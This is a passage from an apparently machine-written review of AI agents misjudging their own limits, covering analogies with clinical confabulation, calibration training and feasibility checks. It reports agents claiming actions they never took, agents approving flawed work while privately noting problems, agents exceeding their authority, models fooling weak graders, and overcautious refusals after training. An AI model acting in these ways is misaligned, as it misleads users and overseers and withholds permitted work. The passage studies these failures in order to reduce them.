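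Fukui, a psychiatrist, hid 16 contradictions in four long documents, including a licence agreement and an investment prospectus. Each contradiction was between two distant sections, such as a clause that capped a payment and another that removed the cap. Ten models reviewed the documents, either as a single agent or as a group of five agents that each received some of the sections. One model could barely do the task. With the other nine, single agents missed 21% to 38% of the contradictions and groups missed 74% to 100%. The groups' higher miss rate needs no clinical explanation, since no agent in a group had the whole document.

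The comparison comes from the transcripts. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 agents wrote in their private records that the contract looked mutual but consistently favoured one side, and listed the sections that showed this. In their final report, they mentioned none of the four contradictions and approved of the team's work. Fukui argues that this was not sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, because the agents had nobody to please. They focused on the quality of the report and on whether they had treated an absent colleague fairly.

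Patients with anosodiaphoria, though, are indifferent to their own disability, whereas the flaw here was in a contract. It is also unclear whether the agents saw the contradictions, because a reader can notice that a contract favours one side without noticing that two of its clauses can't both hold. Fukui uses the term to describe the behaviour, not its mechanism, and does not report how often it occurred. An automated judge that looked for unjustified reassurance was right in only about 17% to 50% of the cases it flagged.

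Ash's background scripts and Claude Sonnet 4.5's unnecessary tool calls fit the description better, because they concern what an agent itself could or should do.

But in Aggarwal's experiment on unpredictable prices, models answered far less often when told to classify the question first. Patients with anosodiaphoria already admit the paralysis, so asking them to state it again would probably not change much. The models had a judgement that affected their choices once they had written it down, so "unused knowledge" describes this more accurately than "indifference".

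### What patients had and models never did

Anosognosia begins with the loss of an ability, but the shopkeeper in Project Vend never had a body, so it had no history of using one.

The nearest equivalent is the model's training text, most of which comes from people with bodies, phones and laptops. That text could give a model a strong expectation that whoever is speaking can visit a customer, and one line of instructions may not overcome it. This explanation uses the same mathematics as the belief-updating account, in which a strong expectation outweighs weak evidence, but it doesn't require any damage.

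In many cases there was also no attempted action for the comparator model to explain. o3, for example, said that it had phoned a company, but it had no phone tool and so could not have tried to call. The comparator model is more relevant to Ash, which did reset its email program and then misjudged the result. The comparator model also can't explain a poor forecast that an agent makes before it starts work.

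Models also differ from patients in their pattern of errors. Patients with anosognosia do not generally overrate their other abilities, but models have been too confident about software repairs, web research and mathematical proofs. Confabulating patients tend to say "I don't know" when asked about an arbitrary date, whereas the models in Yin and colleagues' test often invented a tool instead.

The lack of a body might matter in another way. Humans constantly receive signals about hunger, temperature and other bodily states. These signals reach brain areas including the insula, which several studies have linked to anosognosia. *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025; published in *Neuron* in 2026) argues that AI models lack "internal embodiment", a lasting model of their own internal state.

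Marco Iacoboni, one of the senior authors, said in UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’* that nothing inside an AI system makes a confident mistake costly to it, so it has no reason of its own to avoid one.

The paper's main example does not test that claim. Kadambi and colleagues showed models a few dots arranged like a human figure, and one model described them as a constellation. The mistake shows that the model perceives human bodies poorly, but not that it misjudges its own abilities.

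The predictors built by Kadavath and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues show that models also have some of the internal signals that, according to the argument, they lack. The more important gap may be between these signals and the commitments in a model's output. Kadambi and colleagues propose lasting variables that track things such as uncertainty and workload and influence what the system does. This remedy could still help, because it does not require a biological body.

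### Confabulation as a word and as an explanation

Many writers call a model's false statements "confabulation" without claiming that the cause is the same as in patients. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, give three reasons for preferring the word to the more common "hallucination". A hallucination is a false perception, so that word suggests that a model has sensory experiences. "Confabulation" is also more considerate of people with mental illness and does not imply malice. Third, healthy people confabulate too, so the word need not imply a disorder.

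These are good reasons for choosing the word, but they don't explain why a model makes a false statement. Sui and colleagues do propose a cause, an impulse to turn incomplete information into a coherent story. They found that texts labelled as hallucinations were more story-like than accurate ones. In one of their three datasets, however, people wrote the responses labelled as hallucinations. In the dataset of hallucinations generated by ChatGPT, the difference was small, at 0.655 against 0.638 on a scale from 0 to 1.

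Other researchers use "confabulation" for different things. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves it for errors that a model makes however someone asks the question, as if it lacked the knowledge. If the model can answer an equivalent question correctly, the paper calls the error a "semantic illusion". *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses the term for its test data, which are answers that people invented to questions they couldn't answer. Dixit and colleagues count any note that omits the right object as a confabulation. An agent that knows it has no phone but says it made a call would not be confabulating under the first definition, although many people would say it was.

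*The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (2026) makes a much stronger claim. It calls the parallel between models' errors and confabulation in Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, formal and "not metaphorical". One line of its comparison pairs a patient's belief in a false memory with a model's fluent, confident output. But fluent output is not the same as belief, since a model can write just as fluently in the voice of a character whose opinions it represents internally as false.

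"Fabricated action" is a safer term than "confabulation" for an agent's report of something it did not do, because it implies nothing about belief or intent. "Confabulation" in the clinical sense implies that there is no intent to deceive.

### The dispute over o3

Deceit is one proposed explanation for why OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code on a laptop and made phone calls. It also told one user that it had spent a weekend reading documents it had processed in 36 seconds. Some commentators thought o3 was improvising what a person would say, because the weekend claim was obviously false and gained it nothing, but a human given the same job might have said it truthfully. Others thought training had taught o3 to exploit its graders. A grader model that can't check what happened may give a higher score to an answer that claims careful work than to one that admits a gap.

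The explanation that o3 is **playing a human character** accounts well for the content of its claims, since people have laptops and weekends. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether playing a character changes what a model treats as true. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin and used probes to measure how far the model represented as true those of the figures' beliefs that are now known to be false. On their scale, 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones.

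Training the model on 300 answers in a character's voice made it identify as that character 98% of the time, but raised its probe score for the false beliefs by only 0.05. When a user challenged these beliefs, the model defended them 14% of the time. A more thorough method of character training raised the score by 0.12, and the model defended the beliefs 62% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues tested claims about the world, not about the model itself, and acknowledge that probes may measure something other than belief. But their results suggest that a model could claim to own a laptop while representing that claim as false, which a confabulating patient would not do.

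**Reward for confident completion.** Yin and colleagues found that rewarding a small model for successful results made it invent missing tools far more often. But the model sometimes invented tools before this training, so the training cannot be the only cause. A model's claim to have spent a weekend reading also seems unlikely to earn a better score, unless the grader takes it as a sign of effort.

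Some false claims may be attempts to please the user. Luna said it had recommended tea that the shop did not sell because of conversational pressure, and a user who asks for a calculation would presumably like to hear that it was done. This explanation works less well when no user would be pleased by the claim. In the AI Village, o3 told other agents about a contact list that did not exist. The shopkeeper in Project Vend kept insisting on its story after employees told it the story was wrong.

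Some errors may come from missing information. A model may no longer have a record of how it reached an answer. If a user then asks how it did the calculation, it has to reconstruct the method, and "I ran it in Python" is a likely guess. Tekofsky explained o3's imaginary contact list by a similar loss of information. But missing information can't explain errors that persist when the right information is in the model's context. The shopkeeper made its error even though its instructions identified it as a digital agent, and a model in the household tests kept using many of the objects it had just learned were absent.

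**Deceit.** To lie, a model must represent a statement as false and make it in order to mislead someone. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) found that an agent's internal activity could reveal, well before it acted, whether it would be honest or deceptive. Changing that activity also made the agents more honest. Researchers could look for the same signs in false claims about laptops. They would also need to show that the claim depends on whether it could mislead someone. A probe for truth could not establish deceit by itself, because a model playing a human character may also represent its claim as false.

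The table gives an observation that would count against each explanation, including the clinical one.

| Explanation of o3's claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Confabulation in the clinical sense | The model represents the claim as false while making it |
| Playing a human character | It makes as many false claims about things that only software could do |
| Reward for confident completion | Copies trained with and without that reward make false claims equally often |
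| Pleasing the user | It makes the same claims when the user clearly hopes to hear "I can't" |
| Missing information | It makes the same claims with a complete record and tool list in view |
| Deceit | It makes the same claims when they could not mislead anyone |

The evidence about o3 is too limited to choose between these explanations, and several could be true together. The imaginary laptop could come from human text, a lost record could create the gap, and training could make the model fill the gap instead of admitting it. The claim about the weekend was unlikely to fool anyone, which is evidence that the model wasn't being deceitful when it made that claim. It is weak evidence about the claims to have run code, which a user might well believe.

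### Which explanation fits which limit

Playing a human character is the most plausible explanation for how agents misjudge limits of form. A human shop manager could truthfully have mentioned details like the shopkeeper's blazer and Luna's signature on the lease. Anosognosia fits poorly, because these agents had not lost a body. However, this judgement depends on a few reports and on indirect evidence from historical role-play. A direct test would be to tell the same agent in some runs that it is a human shop manager and in others that it is software, then count how often it promises to appear in person.

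Agents' failures to recognise the limits of their setup probably have more than one cause. In the household tests, naming the missing objects reduced errors, so a lack of information explains some of them, but some models still tried to use those objects. When its search tool was broken, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed to admit it far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, which suggests that training can change this habit. The comparator model may apply to a smaller group of cases, in which an agent attempts an action, gets evidence that the action failed and still reports success, but nobody has shown that it does.

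The clinical theories add least to explaining how models judge the limits of their skill. The three models that Suvarna and colleagues tested gave fairly similar forecasts despite very different success rates. These were separate, undamaged models, so damage can't be the reason, although the weakest model's forecast would have looked like anosognosia if it had been a damaged copy of the strongest. A simpler explanation is that a model's forecast depends mainly on a general idea of what AI systems can do, and too little on its own record.

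## Training agents to predict their own failure

A developer can try to correct an agent's forecasts of its own success by training it on its successes and failures. Ordinary reinforcement learning already uses those results, but it rewards the agent for succeeding and ignores what it says about its chances. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else. An agent with a 5% chance of success can expect a reward of 0.05 from an attempt and nothing from admitting that it can't do the task, so it should always try. Claiming to be certain doesn't reduce its reward either.

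In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their reward treated refusals and wrong answers alike. Correct answers rose from 60% to 64%, but wrong answers also rose, from 26% to 36%, as refusals fell from 14% to almost none.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how this kind of training affects stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, sometimes with one or both missing. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. The trained model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that is wrong 37% of the time would get exactly these scores if it claimed to be certain of every answer.

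### A reward for honest probabilities

The remedy is to score the stated confidence as well, using a proper scoring rule. This is a formula that gives the best average score to a forecaster who states the true probability. The Brier score is one such rule, and as a reward it becomes

r = 1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true probability of success is p, the agent earns 1 − (1 − c)² with probability p and 1 − c² with probability 1 − p. Its average reward is therefore

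p[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p)[1 − c²] = 1 − p + 2pc − c² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

The term p(1 − p) reflects how unpredictable the task is, and no forecast can change it. The last term penalizes a wrong forecast and is zero only when c equals p, so an honest forecast gets the best expected score.

Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35% of its repairs but, on average, gave the repairs it had finished a 73% chance of success. The table shows the expected reward for different forecasts on a task with p = 0.35. The last column uses a simpler reward, 1 − |c − Y|, which is not a proper scoring rule.

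| Stated confidence | Average Brier reward | Average simpler reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

With the Brier reward, the honest forecast of 0.35 earns about 0.77 and the inflated one about 0.63. The simpler reward is highest for a forecast of 0, so it would teach an agent to report 0 for every probability below 50%.

An agent trained only on a Brier reward could do best by failing on purpose. If it is sure to fail and forecasts 0, it earns the full reward of 1, which is more than an honest forecast earns on average when the probability of success, p, is 0.35. Damani and colleagues fixed this by giving 1 point for a correct answer and subtracting the squared error of the forecast. An honest forecaster then earns p² on average, so raising its probability of success always raises its expected reward.

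Some proper scoring rules cannot replace the Brier term. A logarithmic rule, for example, penalizes confident errors without limit. Under it, a model that reports its confidence honestly would receive an average reward of about −0.30 for an answer with a 35% chance of being right, but 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong, so it would again gain by giving wrong answers.

### Confidence in single answers

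Damani and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), trains a model to work out an answer, analyse its uncertainty and then state its confidence. On the questions with missing paragraphs, the model's calibration error was 0.03 and its AUROC was 0.69. Its accuracy was 62%, about the same as after ordinary training.

The reward mattered more than the instruction to analyse uncertainty. When the team gave that instruction to the model with ordinary training, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

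This is after-the-fact confidence, so it is not available to an agent that is still deciding whether to accept a job.

### Scoring every step against the final outcome

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara applied the Brier reward to whole tasks. The agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, worked in three text simulations: household chores in ALFWorld, text adventures in TextWorld and online shopping in WebShop. At every step, Hathidara prompted the agent to choose one action and state its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the whole attempt would succeed.

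In live training, the agent made six attempts at each task. A program marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and that result became the label for every step of the attempt. In a failed attempt, a step at which the agent stated an 80% chance of success earned a reward of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, while a step at which it stated 20% earned 0.96. The training compared each step's reward with the group average and made the better outputs more likely. It did the same with the reward for completing the task, so the agent learned to do tasks and to forecast at the same time. Nobody had to judge individual actions, which would be difficult when a task can be completed in many ways.

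Hathidara also trained the model offline, on recordings of the untrained agent. The model saw the beginning of a recorded attempt and was rewarded for repeating the next recorded action and predicting how the attempt ended. On new recordings, the AUROC of its confidence rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 in TextWorld and from 0.46 to 0.85 in WebShop. The 10% of steps with the highest confidence were about 4.3 times as likely as the average step to come from a successful attempt.

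The choice of formula made little difference to how well the forecasts separated successes from failures. In WebShop, six formulas for rewarding confidence gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, while training without any such reward gave 0.56. The six included the improper rule in the table above, which distorts the level of the forecasts, but AUROC does not measure that distortion.

Before training, the model already contained some of the information needed to predict its own success. How evenly it spread probability over possible next words predicted success with AUROCs of 0.74, 0.67 and 0.81 in the three simulations, all well above those for its stated confidence. Training may therefore have partly taught the model to report information that was already in its output probabilities but that it had not used when stating its confidence.

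For the live test in ALFWorld, Hathidara trained four versions of the agent, each with a form of the Brier reward plus a small bonus for moderate or varied forecasts. Their calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. A control version, rewarded only for doing the tasks and writing its confidence in the right format, ended at 0.43. The success rate stayed at 19% to 20% throughout.

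Much of the drop in calibration error came from the agent lowering its average confidence from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Failed attempts take more steps than successful ones, so only about 6% of all steps came from successful attempts. An agent that forecast 6% at every step would have had almost no calibration error, but like Agent C in the earlier example, it could not have used its forecasts to choose between tasks.

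The agent also got better at ranking successful attempts above failed ones. Over the first three steps of each attempt, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.71 for the control. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

### Which tasks, or which attempts

A single AUROC over all steps mixes differences between tasks with differences between attempts, as in the earlier example of two repairs. It also reflects how far along each attempt is.

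A late step probably belongs to a failed attempt, so a step's position is a good predictor of failure. In the offline recordings, a predictor using only the step number and the length of the model's output matched or beat the trained confidence in two of the three simulations.

| AUROC in offline recordings | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained confidence | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
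| Step number and output length only | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Trained confidence, adjusted for both | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Untrained confidence, adjusted for both | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The adjusted figures show that training added something beyond position and length. But the recordings contain only one attempt per game, so they can't separate a hard task from an attempt that is going badly.

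The live test ran each task several times, so Hathidara could compare attempts at the same task as well as attempts at different tasks. Between different tasks, the AUROC over the first three steps rose from 0.83 before training to between 0.85 and 0.90 afterwards. Between successful and failed attempts at the same task, it was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards, with no reliable change. The agent had mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and had not clearly learned to recognise a bad attempt at a task it could sometimes do. This negative result is weak, because only 7 to 13 tasks had both outcomes before and after training.

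The AUROC improved most clearly at the first step, before the simulation had given the agent any feedback, rising from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. In a separate check with random sampling switched off, the untrained agent stated exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks.

An agent that has to accept or decline a task immediately could use this early signal, though Park and colleagues would class an AUROC of up to 0.7 as low to marginal. An agent that can take a few steps before deciding would gain little from the training. If it had used its average confidence over the first three steps to pick half of the tasks, it would have succeeded on 36% of those tasks before training and 35% to 36% afterwards. Accurate self-knowledge would also help a misused or misaligned agent, which could pick the harmful tasks it was most likely to complete.

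The other live results are less conclusive. In TextWorld, the agent got better at telling its good attempts from its bad ones early on, but a control experiment was not enough to establish that the confidence reward was the cause. With a 14-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld, AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73, which could be due to chance. The WebShop agent succeeded in under 2% of live attempts, too few to evaluate its forecasts. Each live version also had only one training run.

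These results all come from small models in simulations where a program can verify whether the task is done. Outside a simulation, the label may come from a grader that an agent can fool with a false report. The Brier reward would then train the agent to predict the grader's verdict, and a high forecast could mean only that the report is likely to convince the grader.

### Asking for help, giving up and confessing

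An agent that expects to fail can seek help, which is more useful than just reporting a low chance of success. *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness* (Qiao, Qiu and colleagues, ACL 2025) presents KnowSelf, a method for training agents to decide when they need help.

The researchers first had a model choose the next action at many points in tasks with known solutions. If its choice was right, they labelled the situation as one for fast thinking. If the choice was wrong but the model corrected it when prompted to think again, they labelled the situation as one for slow thinking. If the second choice was also wrong, they treated the model as needing outside knowledge, which in these experiments was a short written rule, such as putting down one object before picking up another. They then trained the model to produce a special marker when it needed to reflect or look up a rule.

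In ALFWorld, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KnowSelf completed 84% of tasks while looking up a rule for 15% of its actions. Three versions of the model that received rules at every step completed between 41% and 78%. Gemma 2B looked up rules for 26% of its actions, as one would hope from a weaker model. But KnowSelf predicts only whether the next action will be right, and an agent could get every early step right without help and still be unable to finish the task.

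Guan and colleagues' method, CaRL, trains a model to admit when it cannot solve a problem. The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. With this reward alone, Qwen3-8B's refusals on Countdown fell from 14% to 0.5% of responses. The researchers argue that refusals were too rare during training for the model to learn when refusing would score higher than a wrong answer. They therefore replaced the final answer in each failed attempt with an admission of failure and a summary of the work so far, and also trained the model on these edited attempts. Wrong answers on Countdown fell from 26% to 2% of all responses, while correct answers rose from 60% to 61%.

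The model still has to work on a puzzle before it gives up, and on the hardest level its responses averaged more than 6,000 tokens. An agent could use this skill before promising to do a task only if it had the time and compute for a trial run.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for getting a model to report its failures after it finishes a task. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a separate report, called a confession, listing what the answer should have done, whether it did so and what was uncertain. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, and an admission never lowers the reward for the answer. In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" but got the counts wrong, then admitted in the confession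 that it had not complied.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases on average. The 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so if it had broken instructions half of the time, it would have hidden or missed about 9% of the violations.

Confessions may also be harder to corrupt than answers. When OpenAI trained both against a weak grader, the model learned to fool the grader with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate. Confessions may therefore help detect fabricated actions, such as a false claim to have run code, if the model has some record of what it did.

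Confessions are much less useful for revealing what an agent lacks the skill to do. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise that it had made a mistake. An agent that wrongly believes its repair works will honestly report that it works. Confessions also come too late for anyone who relied on the agent's promise to do the job.

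### New tasks and new tools

Models trained to predict their own failure usually do so less accurately when the task changes. On six other sets of questions, the RLCR model's calibration error was 0.21, seven times its error on the kind of question it had trained on. This was still lower than the untrained model's error of 0.40 and the 0.46 of the model given ordinary training.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to estimate, partway through a task, how many more tokens they would need, or to declare the task impossible. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at predicting whether it would finish rose from 25.5% to about 90% after training on examples. But accuracy can overstate this ability when a model usually fails. The much larger Qwen3 235B solved only 7% of these puzzles, so calling every one of its attempts impossible would be right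 93% of the time.

The team then moved three trained models between Sokoban and an information-search task. The models kept only 17% to 36% of the reward they had earned on the original task, and their judgements about whether they would finish were right 41% to 50% of the time. The format of their answers transferred better than their ability to judge. Similarly, Izawa and colleagues trained models to report quantization, but these models failed on new rounding methods.

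CaRL carried over better, at least from one number puzzle to another. On Sudoku, which the CaRL training did not include, Qwen3-8B's wrong answers fell from 43% to 17% of responses, and its correct answers stayed at about 46%.

The best evidence about unfamiliar tools comes from changing an agent's harness (the prompts, memory and control code around the model) without changing the model's weights. *HERA* (Luo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of tasks with the same request. The agent could complete one task in each pair, but the researchers had made the other impossible by altering the environment. An automated process examined failures, revised the harness and created new pairs aimed at the agent's remaining weaknesses.

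The final harness was tested on 60 new pairs of tasks from different subject areas, with different data and tools. With it, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly declined 83% of the impossible tasks, up from 62%, and completed 77% of the possible ones, up from 68%. The same harness, with no model-specific changes, raised the rate of correct refusals in 19 other models by an average of 15 percentage points.

This may have carried over so well because HERA's impossible tasks mostly test limits of setup, such as a missing record. The record is missing for every model, so every model benefits from checking for it. Limits of skill differ between models, so instructions that make one agent turn down difficult repairs could make a stronger agent turn down repairs it would have completed.

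### When abilities change

A forecast can also go out of date while the task stays the same. Suppose training has correctly taught an agent to give a certain kind of repair a 35% chance of success. Its developer then adds a better debugging tool, which raises the true chance to 70%. If the agent still estimates 35% and accepts only jobs with a chance above 50%, it will keep declining these repairs, even though it would now probably complete them.

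The risk depends on where the labels come from. Hathidara's offline method scores confidence against recordings of the untrained agent, so it teaches the model to predict how an earlier version of itself would perform. KnowSelf's first labels also describe the model before training, but training then makes the model more capable. A second stage, which uses the trained model's new mistakes, should correct some of this mismatch.

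Live training avoids the problem while it lasts, because it checks each forecast against the agent's latest results. In TextWorld, Hathidara's agent raised its success rate from 15% to 26% while it was learning to forecast. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR may carry over to new questions partly because the forecasts have to track a changing success rate during training. After training stops, the forecasts are no longer corrected when the success rate changes.

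Researchers could test whether a trained agent's forecasts have become outdated by giving it a better tool, or taking one away, and measuring whether its forecasts change as much as its success rate. If they don't, the developer could retrain the agent or correct its forecasts using recent results. Some of the models in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment became more selective after failures within one conversation, but an agent would need to retain what it learned in later conversations.

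### Needless refusals

Training an agent to admit failure can teach it to refuse everything. When Lin and colleagues used reinforcement learning without first training on examples, one resulting model called every task impossible. Guan and colleagues trained a comparison model on a fixed set of correct solutions and suitable refusals. It did well on Countdown, but on Sudoku it refused 95% of the puzzles and solved none. Before the training, it had solved 47%.

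Rewarding only correct refusals can have the same effect. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) searched for better harnesses for GPT-5.5 using tasks with a hidden or obvious obstacle, such as an order that lacks the item the customer wants to exchange. In one search, they kept whichever harness led the agent to stop most often for the right reason. On new retail tasks that the agent could complete, its success rate fell from 59% to 28%. It did not improve on new tasks with obstacles, stopping correctly on eight of 32 both before and after the search.

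In a second search, the score also counted completed tasks. The chosen harness completed 59% of the new feasible tasks and stopped correctly on ten of the 32 infeasible ones. The difference between eight and ten could easily be chance, because the team ran each task only once. Rewarding completed work seems to have prevented the needless refusals, but it did not reliably teach the agent to recognise new obstacles.

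Luo and colleagues improved results on both kinds of task, possibly because they kept creating new pairs and adopted a revised harness only if two scores held up on a separate set. The first score was the share of impossible tasks the agent declined. The second was the share of pairs in which it got both tasks right, which is zero for an agent that refuses everything.

Milder underconfidence at the start of a task can be missed when calibration error is measured over all steps. Two of Hathidara's four live versions had the lowest calibration error by that measure, but the agent's average confidence over the first three steps was only 10% to 11%, while 19% to 20% of those steps belonged to successful attempts. Those early estimates matter because an agent would decide at the start whether to take a job.

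A cut-off that works on one set of tasks may stop too many good runs on another. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the outcomes of coding runs to train a separate small model to monitor an agent and stop runs that seem likely to fail. They set the cut-off to stop at most 5% of the successful runs in a calibration set. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the monitor stopped 1% of successful runs on SWE-bench Verified tasks but 28% on harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where it also stopped half of the failing runs. It stopped none of the failing Verified runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which comes from a model family absent from the monitor's training data.

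CaRL builds its threshold into the reward. The points it awards match the stakes in Barkan and colleagues' contracts, so the threshold is again 50%. That is too low for an agent whose broken promises cause serious harm, and too high for one whose failed attempts cause none. To change it, a developer would have to retrain the model with different rewards. If the agent instead states a calibrated probability, the developer can set a different threshold for each kind of commitment without retraining.

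## Checks before an agent makes a commitment

A developer can also add checks without changing how well the agent knows its own abilities. Anthropic and Andon Labs did this in the second phase of Project Vend, which Anthropic described in December 2025. In the first phase, the shopkeeper agent often responded to product requests immediately, quoting a low price and an optimistic delivery time. In the second, they prompted it to check both with its research tools before replying. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Anthropic counts this among the changes that helped most.

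The agent also had better information to check against. It could see what it had paid for each item in stock, look up prices and delivery details in a web browser, and keep records of customers and orders. It could also send payment links, so that customers paid before it ordered anything. Anthropic still gave it no way to pay suppliers, so a person had to approve every purchase. This approval was a firmer check than the one on prices and delivery times, which worked only if the agent followed its instructions.

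Weeks in which the shop lost money became rare. The checks can't account for all of the improvement, because Anthropic also replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and its employees grew tired of pressing the agent for discounts. Anthropic doesn't report how many promised delivery dates the shop met.

A second agent, acting as the shopkeeper's chief executive, was much less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. When an employee proposed fixing the price of a large onion order months in advance, both agents were ready to sign. Another employee then told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper also tried to hire a security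 officer for $10 an hour, although it had no authority to employ anyone. Looking up prices and delivery times would not have prevented either commitment.

### Scoring what a robot can do

Roboticists met this problem earlier, because a language model may suggest things that a robot can't do. Asked to help with a spilled drink, it might offer to vacuum when there is no vacuum cleaner in the room. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, dealt with this by adding a separate estimate of what was possible. Their system, SayCan, works as follows:

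1. The robot has a fixed list of skills, such as "pick up the sponge".
2. The language model gives each skill a probability of being a useful next step.
3. A second network looks at the scene and estimates the probability that each skill would succeed there.
4. The program multiplies the two probabilities, and the robot performs the skill with the highest product.
5. The process repeats until the highest-scoring option is "done".

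Suppose no sponge is in view. "Pick up the sponge" might score 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.1 for feasibility, so their product is 0.06. "Find a sponge" might score 0.3 and 0.9, with a product of 0.27, so the robot looks for one. It never scores vacuuming, because that skill isn't on its list.

In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of 101 instructions, compared with 67% without the feasibility estimate. The robot completed 74% of the instructions there and 60% in a real kitchen. When the team added skills for using drawers, all 21 plans were correct, but the robot carried out only a third of them. An agent therefore needs more than a correct plan to justify promising a result.

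The feasibility estimates also had a weakness. They predicted whether a controller trained by trial and error in a simulator would succeed, but the real robot used a different controller, which had learned from demonstrations. Ahn and colleagues traced 35% of the errors to the feasibility estimates and the rest to the language model.

SayCan also cannot decline a task when every score is low, because it always picks the best option on its list. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that tasks requiring a skill missing from the list remain unsupported.

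Feasibility estimates can also make it easier to plan several steps ahead. Khetarpal and colleagues had a language model list the actions that were possible in a situation, then predict the outcomes of only those actions. They call this a partial world model. With 20 conceivable actions at each step, a four-step plan could follow any of 20⁴ = 160,000 sequences. If only five of the actions are possible at each step, the number falls to 5⁴ = 625.

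In a test with three blocks, the partial model needed 2.75 simulations on average to find a rewarding plan, while a model that considered every action found none in four simulations. These averages cover only four runs. The language model's list of possible actions was imperfect. The planner needed about 16 calls to the language model instead of 43 when a program supplied a correct list. If the list leaves out a necessary action, the search can never succeed, so Khetarpal and colleagues propose giving unlisted actions a small chance of being tried.

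### Asking when several actions remain plausible

A robot may not know which of several actions it can do is the one the user wants. If someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls, one plastic and one metal, the robot should ask which one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should ask. A language model writes four possible next actions, and the program adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then gives each option a probability, and the program discards those below a cut-off. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

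The cut-off comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers. The researchers labelled the right option in 400 scenarios and recorded the probability that the model had given it. Suppose that probability was at least 0.2 in 85% of the scenarios. Keeping every option rated 0.2 or higher should then keep the right one in about 85% of new scenarios. (The actual method adds a small correction for the limited number of labelled cases.)

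This works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but a worse model has to ask for help more often. On kitchen tasks with a target of 85%, a robot using Google's PaLM-2L asked 67% of the time, and with GPT-3.5 it would have asked 86% of the time. The guarantee also depends on the new scenarios being like the labelled ones and on the person giving correct answers.

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the chosen action, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. In the kitchen test, KnowNo arrived at a correct plan 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks.

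Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) dropped that assumption in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their system takes several possible movements from the robot's controller, predicts how each would turn out and describes the outcomes in words. A model that handles images and text then judges which outcomes fit the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If one movement remains after calibration, the robot performs it, and if several remain, it asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movements and trains on the corrections. Asking what the user meant would not help in that case, because the robot lacks the skill.

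Another difficulty is that a doubtful movement early in a task can ruin a later one. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) therefore sets the threshold for calling an expert by running whole tasks and checking whether they succeed.

### The same model with different controls

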